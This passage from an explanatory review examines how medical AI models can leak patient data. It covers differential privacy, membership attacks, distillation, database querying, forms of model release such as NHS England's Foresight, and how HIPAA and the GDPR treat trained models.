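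In their own experiments, the gap in AUROC between the best and worst age groups grew from 0.039 to 0.044 for models pre-trained on chest X-rays, and from 0.050 to 0.062 for those pre-trained on unlabelled photographs. It shrank slightly for models pre-trained on labelled photographs, which became much worse for everyone. Patients aged 70 and over usually had the lowest AUROC, but they are not a small minority in these datasets, and the five findings tested are all fairly common. The study therefore provides little evidence about rare diseases, where the loss should be largest.

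### Private pre-training at scale

VaultGemma has a billion parameters and was the largest openly released language model with fully private training when it came out in 2025. No larger one seems to have followed in the research literature. Sinha and colleagues compared it with two ordinary models:

| Test, score in % | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
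| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the performance gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 recipe. VaultGemma's scores drop sharply on trivia, as expected if the noise added during training mainly removes facts that appear in few documents.

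*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of correct facts in text written by the same three models. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2.

Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy. They prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even when they counted matches with up to 10% differences. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested reproduced some of their training text.

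Nobody appears to have published a model of patient event sequences pre-trained with differential privacy. Such pre-training is difficult with hospital datasets because they contain so few people. VaultGemma used an average of about 518,000 sequences per training step, more than twice the number of patients in Stibbe and colleagues' entire training set.

By a rough calculation, patient-level protection at ε = 2 would need a σ of about 66 if all 228,508 patients took part in each of 1,000 steps. The noise in each update to their 49.5-million-parameter model would then be about twice as long as the longest possible average gradient, compared with about 4% of that length for VaultGemma. With 100 million patients, the noise would be under 1% of that length. Training can sometimes succeed despite long noise vectors, because the noise spreads over every parameter and partly cancels out between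 steps. Still, developers with access to very large patient populations are best placed to train privately.

### Whether the noise is worth it

Zhumagambetov and colleagues argue that existing differential privacy methods would make synthetic hospital data less useful without making it more private. Their attacks on ordinary generators did no better than chance once the training set exceeded about 500 stays, so they see little leakage for noise to remove. They add that noise can make training unstable, and that developers often choose a large ε to keep the data useful. The synthetic financial data that contained real people's names, for example, had a claimed ε of 8.

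That example is a good argument against weak guarantees, but it doesn't show that strong ones are useless. An ε of 8 allows a lot of leakage, and a guarantee for single records protects a person less if their name appears in many of them. Zhumagambetov and colleagues also did not test a differentially private generator, so they measured neither the loss of usefulness nor any gain in privacy.

Differential privacy also works better with more patients. Private training uses small random batches drawn from the full dataset. If the batch size stays the same, adding patients lowers each one's chance of entering a batch, so less noise gives the same ε. They see a further conflict between the use of these small batches and their finding that larger training sets are safer, but the two are consistent.

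The main argument for adding noise is that it protects patients whose exposure an audit misses and guards against attacks the audit did not test. Zhumagambetov and colleagues measured only average attack success, which can hide a few highly exposed patients. They expect the apparent safety margin to shrink as attacks improve, and a hospital cannot recall synthetic records that others have already copied.

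The value of that protection depends on the data. A hospital using vital signs from thousands of general intensive-care patients might reasonably decide that the remaining risk doesn't justify much loss of accuracy. The case for noise is much stronger if an HIV clinic wants to publish a model's weights, because membership alone would reveal a diagnosis. But a clinic with 2,000 patients would need over a hundred times as much noise in each update as a hospital with 228,508, if both used all their patients in every step, trained for the same number of steps and had a similar ε.

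## Other defences and the terms of release

Many developers will not accept the loss of accuracy from differential privacy, and a small clinic may be unable to train with it. Both can still make leaks less likely by changing how they train a model or restricting how people use it. But these measures provide no proven limit on what could leak, so developers have to rely on audits, which may miss the most exposed patients.

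### Changing the data or the training

Some measures alter the weights themselves, so whatever protection they give continues after the developer publishes the model.

Removing duplicates stops training from reinforcing the same details many times. This works for accidental copies, such as two files for a patient registered twice, but much of the repetition in medical records is real. Deleting a dialysis patient's recurring codes also removes evidence of how ill the patient is. The developers of Delphi-2M, the trained version of the Delphi model described earlier, accepted that loss. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* reports that they kept only the first occurrence of each diagnosis, so the model cannot distinguish someone who has had pneumonia once from someone who has had it ten times.

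Early stopping has a mixed record. It protected most of the highly exposed patients in Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray classifiers, but barely changed how well Stibbe and colleagues' model retained the planted labels. The average loss on held-out patients can keep falling while the model memorises a few training patients, so it is an unreliable signal of when to stop. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, also discourages the model from fitting individual records.

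A smaller model has less room for individual records. Delphi-2M has about 2.2 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 402,799 people from UK Biobank, a long-term study of about 500,000 British volunteers. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity divided equally is about 20 bits per person, compared with 780 in Stibbe and colleagues' model. Each of Delphi's 1,257 disease tokens takes about 10 bits to specify, so 20 bits would hold two arbitrary diagnoses without their dates. As before, this is only an average. A very small model may also predict less well.

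Adding patients reduces each person's influence on the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a large or varied dataset as a safeguard without testing for leaks of individual records, because models trained on enormous collections also memorise. If several hospitals pool records they have de-identified differently, the differences may also reveal which hospital a record came from.

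### Restricting outputs and queries

An owner who keeps the weights private can also limit what users see. Suppose the model gives the invented patient a 5.4% probability of alcohol dependence, and would have given 4.6% if it had not been trained on her record. An interface that rounds to whole percentages returns 5% in both cases. Rounding weakens a membership attack but does not stop it, because over hundreds of tokens some small differences will still change the rounded figure.

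Rounding the reported probability does nothing if the interface also returns continuations, since an attacker can estimate the probability by counting how many contain the event. Telling 5.4% from 4.6% this way takes about 3,000 continuations, or a month at a limit of 100 a day. But that limit would make the model useless to a hospital. A hospital that generates 100 continuations for each of 500 patients needs 50,000 a day, and an attacker with access to its account could use the same allowance.

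Tonekaboni and colleagues also suggest logging queries and watching for signs of extraction. Extraction is difficult to detect when an attacker samples continuations just as a clinician would. They regard output filters as a secondary safeguard because the information stays in the model's parameters, and repeated or carefully varied queries may get around the filter. In a clinical model, a filter that blocked every mention of HIV would also block legitimate predictions.

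Once the weights are public, none of these restrictions works, because anyone can run the model without them. If an audit later finds a leak, the developer can retrain the model but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Training a student on other patients' records

A hospital can instead keep its model private and use it to teach a second one, a method called distillation. Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, tried this at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston:

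1. They trained a "teacher" model to read oncologists' notes and judge whether the patient had cancer, whether it was getting worse and whether it was responding to treatment.
2. The teacher labelled 141,377 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV.
3. They trained a "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs on those summaries. The student started from a published model that had never processed Dana-Farber's notes.
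4. They sent only the student to another hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York.

The student had an AUROC above 0.90 for all three judgements at both hospitals. A student taught by Llama 3 70B, a general language model, did much worse, scoring 0.48 at Dana-Farber on whether the patient had cancer. A separate student that predicted survival from scan reports was as accurate as its teacher.

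The evidence on privacy is much weaker. Kehl and colleagues deliberately overfitted a new teacher to 100 notes, then ran a membership attack on it and its student, with another 100 notes as non-members. The attack had an AUROC of 0.71 against the teacher and 0.55 against the student. But the student had failed to learn the task and gave the same outputs for every note, so its outputs could not be used to tell members from non-members. A useful test would need a student that had learned the task. They also tested the attack on only 80 notes, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.59 to 0.82 for the teacher and 0.43 to 0.66 for the student).

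The method should still give Dana-Farber patients some protection, because the teacher passes on only three numbers for each MIMIC-IV summary, which leaves little room for details about any one of them. A teacher that predicts the next event would pass on thousands of probabilities for every token, and Kehl and colleagues warn that distilling a language model could be riskier. Their method does not protect the MIMIC-IV patients, because the student trains directly on their summaries.

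Delphi-2M's developers ran a similar experiment with their model of event histories. They used it to generate 400,000 synthetic histories and trained a second model on those alone. The second model's average AUROC on real held-out people was 0.74, three percentage points below the original's. The synthetic histories were no more similar to the training data than held-out people's histories. If that comparison missed a few copied histories, the second model might still learn them.

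A variant called PATE adds a formal guarantee of differential privacy. Developers train several teachers on separate groups of patients and add noise to their combined answers. The guarantee is possible because each patient can influence only one teacher. Kehl and colleagues suggest using one teacher per hospital, but a patient treated at two hospitals would then influence two teachers and have weaker protection.

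### Querying a database instead of training

A hospital could avoid memorisation by not training on its records. In *Query, Don't Train*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025) gave a language model one patient's details and asked whether that patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The model wrote database queries about similar patients, received only summary statistics, and based its answer on them.

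In a test on people with type 2 diabetes, the method had an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for XGBoost, a standard method trained on the records, and 0.52 for the language model without the database. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. The first two scores each vary by about 0.05 between test runs, so the method may be no better than ordinary training, but it appears competitive on this task.

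Summary statistics can also reveal facts about individuals. Stoisser and colleagues allowed any average over at least two patients, so someone who knows one patient's value can work out the other's from the average of the two. Averages over larger groups can also reveal a patient's value if two groups differ only by that patient. For example, if ten patients took an average of 12 drugs each and nine of them took an average of 11, the tenth must have taken 120 − 99 = 21.

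A second language model checks the queries and is supposed to block small groups and overlapping requests. Stoisser and colleagues admit that the two-patient rule gives limited privacy and plan to add differential privacy. In their example, the system first looked for patients who matched five values exactly, including 71 laboratory tests and 37 drugs. It found none, but a search that narrow could easily match a single person.

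### Four forms of release

The owner's control over a finished model depends mostly on the form of release. Smart Compose, Google's email tool, is the only non-medical example here.

| Form of release | Example | What users receive | Owner's control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | ETHOS | The whole model | Almost none |
| Gated weights | Delphi-2M | The whole model, after approval | Can refuse applicants and enforce a contract |
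| Interface | Smart Compose | Outputs only | Can limit, log or stop queries |
| Secure research environment | Foresight | Results that staff have checked | Can inspect everything before it leaves |

An unrestricted download of ETHOS would go against the current guidance on MIMIC-IV's official page for sharing derived models. Stanford researchers trained CLMBR-T-base, a 141-million-parameter model, on the coded records of 2.57 million patients. They released its weights in 2023 under gated access, which requires users to accept conditions before downloading them.

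Delphi-2M's weights are available through UK Biobank's data access procedure. Borfitz (2025), in *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk*, reports that the purpose was to protect privacy, although Tomas Fitzgerald, one of the developers, finds it hard to imagine anyone identifying a participant.

UK Biobank's rules also support gated access. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* requires researchers to return a model's learned parameters, which other approved researchers can request. Researchers may share a trained model more widely only if it cannot retrieve participants' data or generate equivalent records, real or synthetic. Delphi-2M generates synthetic histories, so open release would seem to break this rule even if the model had memorised no participant's data. Anyone can still train a version of the model without applying for access,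 because the project publishes its code and a synthetic dataset.

Other researchers have adapted Delphi-2M to run entirely in a web browser. This protects the person whose future the model predicts, because their record never leaves their computer. But the browser has to download the model's weights, so if the model was trained on real patients, those patients lose the protection of an ordinary web interface, which keeps the weights on a server.

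The protection that gated access offers also depends on what approved users can do. In *The Adolescent Health Study*, the campaign group medConfidential alleges that UK Biobank's research platform let users download the full dataset, and that copies appeared online. If approved users can share a model's weights as easily, the approval procedure does not protect patients once a copy leaks.

### Why Foresight stayed inside the NHS

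NHS England chose the most restrictive form of release for Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's history. The *Foresight AI case study* describes training data on about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events. Both the data and the trained model stay in a secure environment. Amazon and Databricks supply the computing power but cannot access the data, the model or its outputs.

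The absence of names did not make the data anonymous. ZME Science quotes Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, as saying it is very hard to be certain that nobody could be identified in such rich data.

NHS England paused the project in June 2025 over a different issue. According to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that researchers were training the model on GP data collected for COVID-19 research. NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that its data protection officer would review the matter. A secure environment can keep a model from leaking to outsiders, but developers still need permission to train it.

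*Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (medConfidential, 2026) reports that the researchers had not asked for any outputs to be checked for release before the pause. It argues that large models should never leave such environments, and that researchers should test them inside and export only findings that a person can read and challenge, such as which patients benefit from a drug. This would avoid most of the risks discussed here, but a hospital that wants predictions for its own patients needs either the model or a connection to the environment.

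### Checking a model before export

Secure research environments already check tables and graphs before researchers take them out. Staff might remove a count of two patients from a table because someone could recognise the patients. They cannot check a file of model parameters in the same way. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that these environments had no mature process for checking models and relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

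Software has since made some checks easier. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a package that assesses risky combinations of settings, data and model type before training begins. For example, some settings would let a decision tree create a branch for a single patient. The package can also run simulated attacks on the finished model. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) uses quick checks first, so that staff can run the computationally demanding attacks only on models that look risky.

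These tools mainly suit classifiers, which are much smaller than a model like Foresight. But an environment's staff have an advantage over any outside auditor because they know whose data the model trained on. They could require developers to hold out random patients from the start and to train a copy with planted labels. Knolle and colleagues retrained their small classifiers 200 times, which would rarely be practical for a model trained on 57 million people, so staff might still miss a few exposed patients.

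### Whether a model is personal data

If a model counts as personal data, privacy law restricts who may share it and for what purposes, and patients may be able to demand erasure. A model may still count as personal data even if its training data were de-identified.

In the United States, HIPAA applies to health data held by hospitals, insurers and companies working for them. These organisations can show that data are de-identified in two ways. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small.

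Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that evidence of a model reproducing patient information could undermine Safe Harbor's "no actual knowledge" condition, although the law is unsettled. This could discourage hospitals from running audits, since an audit might give them such knowledge. Expert Determination seems better suited to models, because the expert can consider the results of attacks.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, covers any information about a person who is identifiable by means that someone could reasonably use. In Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board applied this test to AI models. The Board, which represents the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

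- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

Regulators decide case by case, and the Board expects developers to document how well their models resist attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant". An average attack AUROC near 0.5 would be only weak evidence that a model meets the conditions.

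Later developments have made who holds the data more important in deciding whether they are personal. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about coded comments that an EU banking agency had passed to a consultancy. It held that such data are not automatically personal data for every recipient, because their status depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

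Under that approach, a model's weights might be personal data for the hospital that holds the original records, but not for a foreign company with no way to identify the patients. The argument that weights are not personal data is harder to make when they are public, because anyone can download them, including people who know a patient. The EU's AI Act does not resolve the issue because, as Tonekaboni and colleagues note, it sets no threshold for memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference.

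The right to erasure is also hard to apply to a trained model. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe patients who agreed to medical research and later learn that a hospital used their records to train a commercial model. They can withdraw consent, but their data have already influenced the weights. The developer could retrain the model without their records, but copies of the old one may still be in use.

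### Prior knowledge and revealed information

Tonekaboni and colleagues think the law pays too little attention to how a leak happens. They propose placing each case on two axes. The first is the least that someone must already know about a patient to cause the leak. The second is what the model reveals, from details that could be linked to a person to details that identify them directly.

Two of their hypothetical cases are far apart:

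| | Discharge-note assistant | Breast cancer image model |
|---|---|---|
| What the user already has | The opening of a routine sentence about another patient's follow-up | A tissue image from the patient |
| What the model reveals | The patient's name, with a doctor's name and phone number | That the patient was probably in the training data |

The first case is more alarming because a clinician could accept a suggested sentence and accidentally put one patient's details in another's record. The hospital could reduce the risk by removing identifiers before fine-tuning, and should test the assistant with many ordinary prompts before using it. In the second case, membership suggests that the patient had breast cancer, but someone with an image of their tissue may well know that already. Restricting access to the model might be enough.

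The axes are qualitative, and it can be hard to place a case on them. In another example, a user asks for a note about a woman in her thirties and gives the hospital, the month and her symptoms, details that match clues she has posted online. Tonekaboni and colleagues classify this request as requiring no patient-specific knowledge, although they say elsewhere that social media posts can be highly specific to one person.

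The framework also leaves out how many patients a leak affects and how often it happens. A diagnosis that a model reveals for one patient in 200,000 would have the same position as one that it reveals for half of all patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that developers still need clear, testable criteria for deciding when a leak requires action.
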